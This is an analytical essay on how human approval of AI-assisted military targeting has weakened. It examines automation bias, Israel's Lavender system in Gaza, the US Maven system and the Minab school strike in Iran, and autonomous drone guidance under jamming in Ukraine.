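Experience does not always help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study in which inexperienced radiologists tended to follow an AI's recommendation more, but also one in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most. If so, a short familiarisation course could do harm, although their survey compared different people and did not test what happens when someone learns more.

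The content of the training probably matters more. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, whereas the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. An army should want its soldiers to rely more on a well-tested system, as the cadets did. For Patriot crews, Hawley recommends long hands-on training with hard cases, so that they learn when the system tends to fail.

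After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its training, and instructors began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and operators kept rotating out before they became proficient. In 2017, 14 years after the shootdowns killed three airmen, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as planned. The Army may have improved since then.

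Changing the interface is a more direct remedy. In Patriot's automatic mode, the crew had few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it. The Defense Science Board called for new software and displays to give operators more oversight and control. A simple improvement would have been to separate the command that readies a launcher from the command that permits it to fire.

Extra information on the screen can confuse an operator. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite the example of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots lost control of the Airbus amid a flurry of alerts that made it very hard to see what was happening. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research finding that explanations of an AI's reasoning may increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or very demanding, and that designs work best when they make the user verify the output independently.

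Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook's own experiments had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still abandoned it when the robot's answer differed. Deciding first seems to help only if the person has good enough evidence to defend the decision.

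Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that accidents become more likely when developers consult operators only during final testing, because it is then too late to change the basic design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise holds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and proposes that the Pentagon certify systems before it awards a contract. Certification could reveal a confusing launch control or an all-or-nothing automatic mode, but not the ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft in the next war.

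A second reviewer is a powerful safeguard if the two reviewers work independently, but they seldom do. If each misses a fifth of the machine's errors, two independent reviewers would both miss only a twenty-fifth. Captain Rogers was in effect a second reviewer, and he relied on what the first ones told him. People also defer to other people. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent). A reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved a target may approve it with little further checking.

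The second reviewer therefore needs a different source of information, and ideally should not know the first one's verdict. For the Tornado, the second reviewer could have been an officer at battalion headquarters with a picture of the whole airspace. For a proposed building, it could be an analyst who examines recent imagery without seeing the software's score. In the example of 1,000 targets a day, a second check of equal length would raise the number of reviewers on duty from seven to 14, which is feasible, but there is no time for a second check when the missile is 22 seconds away.

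## What happened to human approval of targets in Gaza and Iran?

Officers usually have time to double-check a person or building on a target list. Israeli officers in Gaza from October 2023, and American officers in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, formally approved targets that software had helped produce. In both wars, insiders later told reporters that much of the checking had not happened.

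### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military used different programs for buildings and people. The Gospel, Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and facilities that militants may be using. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation. Lavender marks individuals, and a third program, Where's Daddy?, follows those people and alerts the military when they come home, often to their families.

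Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call (Abraham, 2024). Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war described the system anonymously. In their account, Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People still had to decide what score made someone a target. +972 reports that as many as 37,000 Palestinians were above that threshold during the first weeks of the war. One officer said the total depended on where the army set the threshold, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil-defence workers.

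About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a name. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

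This kind of check can catch only women who were wrongly marked. If the 10 per cent error rate held across all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants even by the army's own criteria, and all the men among them would have passed the check.

The length of the list does not explain such short checks. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, the list would have taken roughly 150 officers a month, which a large army at war could probably have managed. Officers could also have verified identities when names went onto the list, well before an alert that the person had come home. At the last moment, they would then only have had to check who was in the house. The sources said this also went wrong, and that aircraft sometimes bombed a home after the target had left.

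### How many civilians a strike could kill

The same officers described the limits that commanders, rather than Lavender, set on civilian deaths. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the army allowed a strike on a low-ranking militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. For a Hamas commander it accepted as many as 100, as it did when it flattened an apartment block on 31 October 2023.

These limits may well have led to more deaths than misidentification did. In 100 strikes on supposed low-ranking militants, a 10 per cent error rate means ten people wrongly targeted. The limit would have permitted 1,500 to 2,000 bystander deaths in those strikes. The real average was surely lower, but even one bystander killed per strike would mean 100 deaths, ten times the number of people misidentified.

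Lavender's main effect was probably to increase the number of strikes. According to Abraham's sources, the army had previously bombed people in their homes only if they were senior operatives whom staff had vetted at length. With thousands of names ready, commanders could repeatedly apply a permissive limit on civilian deaths. Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of deaths in each, so it makes little sense to attribute them to the software or the policy alone. But commanders controlled both factors, since they also chose the score that made someone a target and decided to attack people at home.

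### What Israel denies

In a statement to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared its material, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that officers weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly described what its directives require, while the six officers described what they and their colleagues did. Officers under pressure may spend only 20 seconds on an independent examination that a directive requires. The accounts do conflict over whether commanders formally dropped the examination in the first weeks, as the officers say.

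Later reporting supports the testimony about the limit on civilian deaths better than some other parts, and Abraham's six sources are no longer the only evidence for it. The New York Times reported in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack, but said its forces obeyed the law.

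The approval time and the error rate still come from anonymous testimony. The sources had first-hand knowledge, and several described their own conduct unflatteringly, which makes it less likely that they invented their accounts. But the 20-second figure comes from one officer describing a personal routine during one period. Without the approval logs, nobody outside the army can say whether that routine was typical or how long it lasted.

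If the testimony is accurate, supervision in those weeks was nominal because commanders had changed the rule. The officers said their superiors had told them they need not check the machine's choices, so an officer who approved a name after a glance was following orders. The main problem would then not be automation bias, in which people trust a machine too much and fail to check it when they could and should.

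### How Maven turns data into proposed targets

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and other sensors with intelligence reports to identify potential targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Maven also proposes which weapon and unit to use, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), and officers are supposed to review every target.

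In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a vehicle that looks like a missile launcher, and a radar signal comes from the same spot. Maven puts both on one map and flags the location. An intelligence officer decides whether the vehicle is a military target and, if so, passes it on. Maven then suggests an aircraft that is close enough and carries a suitable bomb, and a commander decides whether to attack. Reports conflict on how much Anthropic's Claude model, which runs inside Maven, helped suggest targets.

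A fixed site such as a naval base can go through a different process, because it may have been in a database for decades. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues describe this process in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies a database entry labeling the site. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, check the entry and produce coordinates. When the data are old, intelligence officers are expected to update them with recent satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a further, optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

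US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds on average. Planners can settle on fixed targets weeks before a war, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone had to approve each one. By 11 March the number of targets struck had reached 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also quotes an official statement that AI can turn work that took hours or even days into seconds.

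In an older test, Maven identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. The software has presumably improved since. But the worst known error of the war seems to have begun with a database entry rather than a misread image.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged seven to 12, and that three missiles struck the compound. Other accounts mention two. The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack four months later but could not establish how many munitions had hit the school.

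It also could not find a complete list of the dead, which is partly why the tolls differ. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded in the strike (2026). Just Security gives at least 165 dead. Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead in March, and Iranian state media later reported 182, of whom 168 were children and 14 were adults. American press accounts of the Pentagon's internal review give more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Both governments have an interest in the number, but most of the dead were children in every count.

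The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images show that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Barnes and colleagues describe later changes that an attentive analyst could have seen from above: the watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

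One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder's summary of a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office criticised the system in 2020.

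The outdated entry is the best-supported explanation for the strike. In March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told Barnes and colleagues that the DIA's data still labelled the school as a military target and that Central Command had used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. Later reports examine why nobody caught the error and do not dispute this account.

### Ignored warnings and missing staff

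Senior commanders reportedly approved strikes in Iran despite knowing that their data were old. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and that commanders bypassed these warnings. Two sources attributed the decision to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts had been unable to update everything before the attack began.

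The reported warnings were about the age of the data. No published account includes anyone telling the commanders that the building was a school. Their decision was therefore less callous than some headlines suggest, but this does not excuse it, because such a warning is meant to make someone check again before people die. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows the military failed in its legal duty to take all feasible precautions.

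Checking the building first was probably feasible, because it had stood in the same place for years and, unlike a mobile launcher, was not about to move. The deadline came from the order to launch a large assault at the end of February. A commander might argue that rechecking every old entry would have delayed the campaign and lost the element of surprise, but commanders could have attacked the targets with current intelligence first and left the rest for a later day.

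The Pentagon had cut much of the staff who worked to prevent such errors. ProPublica reports that a plan to reduce civilian deaths was close to being implemented when Trump administration officials sidelined it in 2025. The teams that help compile no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals, lost 90 per cent of their staff, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from these offices reviewed the Minab site.

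It is harder to say whether a full team would have saved the school. Ten people could have spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets in about 17 hours, while one person would have needed a week without sleep. A recent satellite image would probably have raised doubts. But the wrong label had gone uncorrected for years before the cuts, so a larger staff might still have missed it.

### Was the software to blame?

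The March inquiry into the Iran school strike looked at AI models and data-processing programs, but officials at first told Barnes and colleagues that ordinary human error was the more likely cause. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign.

The account had changed by September, when Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, listed over-reliance on AI among the causes of the school strike, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, has a headline stronger than the findings it relays. The officials told Bloomberg that staff had used Maven to build and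 vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

The March and September accounts can both be right. The software did not label the school as a naval facility, so it did not cause the original error. But people may have stopped looking for such errors because they thought the software would find them. That would be an error of omission, as in the experiments on automation bias, but staff at Central Command, unlike the participants, were apparently relying on a function that Maven did not have.

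Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir seems to be right that it does not maintain the database, but its statement does not establish whether users understood that Maven would not check the data, or whether Palantir had clearly told them.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that civilian protection had become part of the company's sales message by November. The new functions suggest that an automatic check for stale data was technically possible, and that nobody had insisted on one before the war. Adding them was not an admission of fault, and American courts generally don't accept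 a repair made after an accident as proof of fault, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof 2026) treats the strike as one in a series of American targeting mistakes. An American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and in 2021 US forces killed ten civilians they had misidentified. Barnes and colleagues cite a closer precedent from 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people.

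The Belgrade case makes it plausible that the school would have been on the list without Maven, because a staff working by hand would have started from the same database entry for a building next to the same naval base. But that staff would have worked more slowly, and a shorter list might have left the school out or given someone time to examine it. If commanders had kept Maven but required new imagery for every old entry, the school would very likely have been removed. On present evidence, their decision to use old data did more to cause the strike than the software did, although the software made it easier to attempt 1,000 targets in a day.

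### The unreleased investigation

Cohen's sources say Pentagon analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command then led a separate investigation and in April submitted a report, which Central Command kept.

By early July, commanders had not ordered the usual third stage, in which the DIA reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One linked it to the trouble that followed a 2025 DIA assessment that contradicted President Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites. Another US official said that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

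Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump had first blamed Iran. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that a report could be conclusive. The Pentagon had still not released the report in September, when officials told Bloomberg that it had been almost complete for months.

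The public account therefore rests on officials who spoke anonymously about a document that few people have seen. They agree that the data was outdated, and satellite images and the school's website support this. The claims about ignored warnings and over-reliance on Maven come from fewer people, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own agency to senior commanders or a contractor.

### Nominal approval or a bad decision?

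If Cohen's sources are right, the senior commanders had real control over approval but used it badly. They knew the data were old and had the authority to wait, so a court might find that they breached the duty to verify. Their haste probably made supervision nominal for officers lower down. An officer with a few minutes, a database label and no notice of the 2019 warning could do little more than confirm what was on the screen.

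It is less certain that anyone broke an American rule. Target vetting was optional, and nobody has publicly established whether Central Command did it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Directive 3000.09 largely excludes software that only proposes targets, so nobody needed a waiver under it.

To tell a careful approval from a nominal one in either war, an investigator would need to know which evidence the officer opened, how old it was, and how long the officer spent on it. Time alone could mislead, because someone can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. For Minab, the most useful records would show the date of the newest satellite image the approving officer viewed and who dismissed the warning about old data.

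The number of names officers rejected is also evidence of how well they checked. If Lavender was wrong about one name in ten, careful officers should have rejected about 100 of every 1,000. If they rejected five, they missed at least 95 errors. Even a rejection rate of 10 per cent would not prove that they had rejected the right names, so someone would have to recheck a sample of approved and rejected names against the raw intelligence. The Israeli army reportedly ran a similar check on several hundred names before adopting the lists. Repeating it on names that officers had approved would have shown how many errors their 20-second reviews removed.

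Investigators would also need to know whom the strikes killed. Abraham's sources said that in Gaza, to save time, the army no longer assessed the damage after strikes on low-ranking militants marked by AI.

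## How does the enemy's behaviour reduce human control?

In Ukraine, much of the pressure to approve targets quickly comes from the enemy, whereas in Gaza and Iran it came mostly from the attackers' own commanders. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, hunt the pilots, send more drones at once than crews can handle, and hide equipment or set out decoys. Both have responded by letting software do more of the attack.

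### A drone attack from launch to impact

Many attacks use FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. CSIS's 2025 study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes an attack with VGI-9, a widely used guidance system for these drones. The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers.

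Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN that activates the targeting function, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use it. After launch, the pilot flies the drone towards the front while the screen shows the strength of the radio signal relative to the noise. If the signal falls to the level of the noise, the enemy is probably jamming the drone by flooding its frequencies with radio energy so that it cannot receive commands. The pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area.

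Next the pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. Terminal guidance then steers the drone, even towards a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link works, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest. If the link has failed, the drone completes the attack alone, so a pilot who realises just after lock-on that the vehicle is an ambulance may be unable to stop the drone.

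Jamming is often worst at this stage. Russian units carry portable jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres, and they have larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones, and hills and buildings block the signal.

### How the last human decision moved away from the target

In 2022, pilots mostly steered FPV drones by hand until impact. When jamming cut the link, the pilot lost control and the attack usually failed, because the drone crashed or missed. With terminal guidance, the drone now continues its attack after the pilot has lost control.

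The gap between them has also widened. According to CSIS, targeting software could at first recognise a target from about 300 metres. By 2025 it averaged one kilometre in combat and up to two in the best conditions. The times below assume a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, and the last row assumes a flight of 30 kilometres.

| Last human decision | Distance from target | Time until impact |
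|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand, link intact | None | None |
| Lock-on with early software | 300 m | 11 seconds |
| Lock-on, combat average in 2025 | 1 km | 36 seconds |
| Lock-on in the best conditions | 2 km | 72 seconds |
| Launch, with software choosing the target | 30 km | 18 minutes |

A car in town traffic can drive 500 metres in 36 seconds. Locking on from farther away makes the drone more likely to get past a jammer, but it also gives civilians more time to come near the target while nobody can react.

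The pilot also has to make decisions with a poorer view. Many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video, in which a vehicle a kilometre away may be a few grey dots. In Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), a Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian forces' use of AI, one speaker is delighted that the AI picks out a target from a kilometre away when the operator may not see it. That helps if the pilot then flies closer to look, but a pilot who locks on to a marked shape without being able to tell what it is is supervising in name only, even if the link is perfect.

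Some Ukrainian companies want to make the launch the last human decision. ZIR System makes a targeting module that can accept an uploaded mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without communications. The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $50 to $100 and has a five-step plan, after which the pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on the map. CSIS described full autonomy as the companies' goal, not something Ukrainian units already had. But a drone with a camera, a computer and trained recognition software already has most of what it needs to choose a target, so the remaining step may be a software update.

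### How much terminal guidance helps

Interviewees told CSIS that drones with autonomous navigation succeed in about 70 to 80 per cent of strikes, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones without it. CSIS says this makes success three to four times more likely, although the figures imply 3.5 to 8 times. The benefit is much smaller for the best pilots, who succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand.

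These figures come from people in military organisations and companies, some of whom make the systems, rather than from trials. No one compared the two kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming, and units may well save their guided drones for better opportunities. "Success" is also loosely defined, since operators expect the drone to hit within a reasonable distance of the chosen point, which may disable a tank without destroying it. CSIS also reports that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That is consistent with the success rates, but it probably comes from the same people.

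Even if the real gain is only half as large, commanders have good reason to want it. Raising the success rate from 12 to 40 per cent would cut the number of drones needed for 100 successful strikes from about 830 to 250.

Unless the army launches fewer drones, a higher hit rate increases the number of wrong targets hit. Suppose pilots choose a wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 attacks. At a success rate of 15 per cent, three of those 20 drones hit their target, and at 75 per cent, 15 do. The proportion of hits that are mistakes stays the same. When most drones missed, jamming and bad luck protected some of the people whom pilots had wrongly selected.

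### Too few pilots, too many drones

Drone piloting is dangerous, partly because both sides know how much pilots matter. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece on the Ukrainian front, reports that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week as Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, attacked far behind the front line. Ukrainian frontline units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some are at 30 per cent. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave.

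Terminal guidance partly makes up for this, because steering by hand is the hardest part of the job. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Training that short can teach someone to lock on to a target, but probably not to tell a military van from a family's. If an army uses the software to replace experienced pilots with beginners, a person still approves each target but is less able to recognise a bad one.

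An army can also give each operator more drones. If six drones under one operator reach their targets within the same minute, the operator has ten seconds for each, even when every link works. Adding operators would solve this, but Ukraine is short of them.

Mass attacks put defenders under similar pressure. Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv's air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026) reports that Russia began using jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to shoot down than earlier models, and sending them in waves by day as well as by night. Daily strikes on Kyiv from 22 to 28 September killed 13 residents and injured more than 160. Air defence has become so decentralised that even Nova Poshta, a private delivery company, now shoots down Russian drones, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

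Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can detect and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief defends this, arguing that waiting for approval in a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. That argument is strong for interceptors because their targets have nobody aboard. An interceptor that picks the wrong drone usually only wastes equipment. But falling wreckage can still kill people, and an interceptor could hit a crewed aircraft, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns.

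Large numbers are a weaker excuse for careless approval when the targets are on the ground. Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from video, and people must validate them. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts will approve what they cannot re-examine. But a team with about 12 reviewers on duty at all times could spend ten minutes on each asset, and even a short-handed army could manage that. Reviewers can also work far from the front, whereas pilots often work within range of enemy drones.

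### Decoys and disguise

Decoys and camouflage can fool a person, the recognition software or both. Using a dummy gun, which may lead the enemy to waste a drone, is a legitimate ruse and harms nobody. Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones is worse, because the enemy may respond by attacking real civilian vehicles.

CSIS reports that recognition software helps operators see through decoys and camouflage, but only if engineers keep retraining it on fresh footage, since the enemy changes its tricks. The software also sorts objects by appearance, which doesn't always show how they are being used. ZIR's software, for example, can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry, tanks and trucks. If an army programs a drone to ignore minivans, the enemy could move troops in them, but a drone programmed to target minivans may hit a family. A pilot with a link to the drone can watch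 who gets out, but if there is no link, somebody has to decide before launch how the drone will treat every minivan it might meet.

Terminal guidance also gives the enemy a chance to change the situation between lock-on and impact. Suppose a military driver hears a drone a kilometre away and pulls into a queue of cars at a checkpoint. The drone may stay locked on to the vehicle, but the attack would now endanger civilians who were not nearby when the pilot approved it. The driver would be breaking the law by deliberately using them as a shield, but the attacker would still have to weigh the harm to them. Nobody can do that if jamming has cut the link to the drone.

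An enemy who learns which objects a weapon's software looks for can hide those objects or build cheap copies. Ukrainian experts found that the computer in one Russian drone was not encrypted and said they could read from its code what it had been trained to attack. If it was looking for propane tanks, for example, an empty tank in a field might draw it away from a petrol station. But something harmless that happens to resemble a propane tank could also draw the drone towards people.

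### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

In the best-known early report, from March 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that forces of Libya's Tripoli government had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack quadcopter, against retreating troops and supply convoys in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say whether the Kargu-2 had chosen its targets alone, or identify anyone killed that way, though many headlines announced the first killing by an autonomous drone. The Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, said that an operator had to authorise an attack.

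A more specific claim appeared on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that Ukrainian forces had tested ten drones near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako in Small Wars Journal, summarises his account. By this account, once the drones were in "Terminator mode", they cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without any further human decision. An earlier summary in the same journal, *Line Crossed?* (2026), adds that the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered, that two Russian soldiers died, and that the test was a one-off.

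Kyiv has not confirmed any of this, and its official rules prohibit such attacks. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, because he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules. He may still be telling the truth, and a government would have reasons to stay silent about a test that broke its own policy. But the drones had cut their links, so no operator could have watched through their cameras as they chose targets. The claim that people died must therefore rest on other evidence, and two bodies found later would not show what the software had recognised before it attacked.

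Kokhanovskyy's account is more precise than the UN panel's because it gives a number of drones, a place and a death toll. The panel was more independent, but it did not settle the point that made its report famous. Outsiders cannot verify from either published account that software selected a person and that the person died as a result. In comments to New Scientist relayed by Tom's Hardware, one academic concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. That would explain why the test remained a one-off, but so would legal or diplomatic caution.

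There is better physical evidence for an attack on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones struck at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials and forensic experts. The Molniya drones, a cheap winged type, had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none was transmitting. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

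The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody could stop the drone after launch, but it doesn't prove that the software chose the target. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that Tomahawk missiles were already comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain in the 1980s. They did so to reach a place that a person had selected. The evidence that the Molniya did more is its code, which Ukrainian experts say they examined. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a site such as the petrol station, where the software picked an object to hit, perhaps a propane tank. Reporters photographed the computers from two of the drones, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one used in the fatal strike.

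It is also unclear whether the software's choice caused the deaths. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, the drone crashed into a wall before it reached the petrol station, and its wreckage killed the three civilians. If the experts are right about how the drone worked, a person had already chosen to send it to a place where civilians buy fuel. A live video link would have let that person call off the attack, but they might not have wanted to.

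### What was in use by December 2026

Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine is itself testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Fedorov, who has since left the defence ministry. No deaths from those tests had been reported as of August. Meduza also reports that until then both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

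The newest reports suggest that Russia is going further. Kryzhanivska wrote on 5 December that Russian forces had struck Kyiv three days earlier with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The systems use cheap parts, such as a single-board computer that costs about $100. She also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours and believes Russia is using the city as a test range to improve their guidance.

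None of this shows how many of the drones chose their own targets. "Autonomous guidance" can mean navigating without satellites, guidance in the final approach, or searching for targets, and Ukrainian officials and analysts have an interest in stressing the most alarming of these. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN state as fact that Russian drones and missiles can lock on automatically and continue after losing the operator's link, but they cite Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that weapons that choose their own targets exist.

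The autonomous drones could be especially dangerous when they are successfully jammed. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report from December, quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president. He said that a jammed drone's standard program makes it keep searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another program makes it strike anywhere. If so, jamming a drone over Kyiv may protect a power station but send the drone into an apartment block.

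A weapon's designer decides what it does when jamming cuts its link to the operator. It could crash into open ground, fly home, continue to a target that a person has approved or look for another target. The American directive's rule on when a weapon must break off an attack would make looking for another target hard to justify. Jamming may force an army to do without a live link, but the army can still build drones that attack only targets that a person has approved.

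### Is approval of each attack "effectively dead"?

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the war in Ukraine has left the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead". He argues that approval needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war has undermined all three. He says human input often ends when the weapon locks on to its target, hundreds of metres from impact.

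But a pilot who locks on has approved the attack. Jamming takes away the chance to cancel it afterwards, just as an artillery shell cannot be recalled once fired. Lock-on therefore counts as human-in-the-loop control in the usual sense, provided the pilot could see what the target was. Losing the last 36 seconds is serious, but a smaller loss than Carey's phrase suggests.

The available figures are also evidence against the strong version of the claim. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The share has surely grown since, but CSIS found in 2025 that AI assisted with functions such as recognition and navigation while people still made the decisions to attack. Even the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that hits oil refineries deep inside Russia, relied mainly on manual control for its final approach.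 If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, CSIS was wrong to say that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but one test with ten drones would not change its finding about ordinary practice. The Cipher Brief also calls full autonomy rare.

Operators can override the autonomous functions only while the link works, so CSIS is too reassuring when it says that they can override them.

The fibre-optic drones that Russian forces have used to hunt civilians show that an army can keep its link to a drone even under heavy jamming. Carey concedes this, but he doesn't think it saves the general requirement. The drone must carry the spool and can fly no farther than the cable reaches. The cable also doesn't help with a shortage of pilots, because someone still has to fly each drone to the end, so an army short of people will still be tempted by software that needs less of their time.

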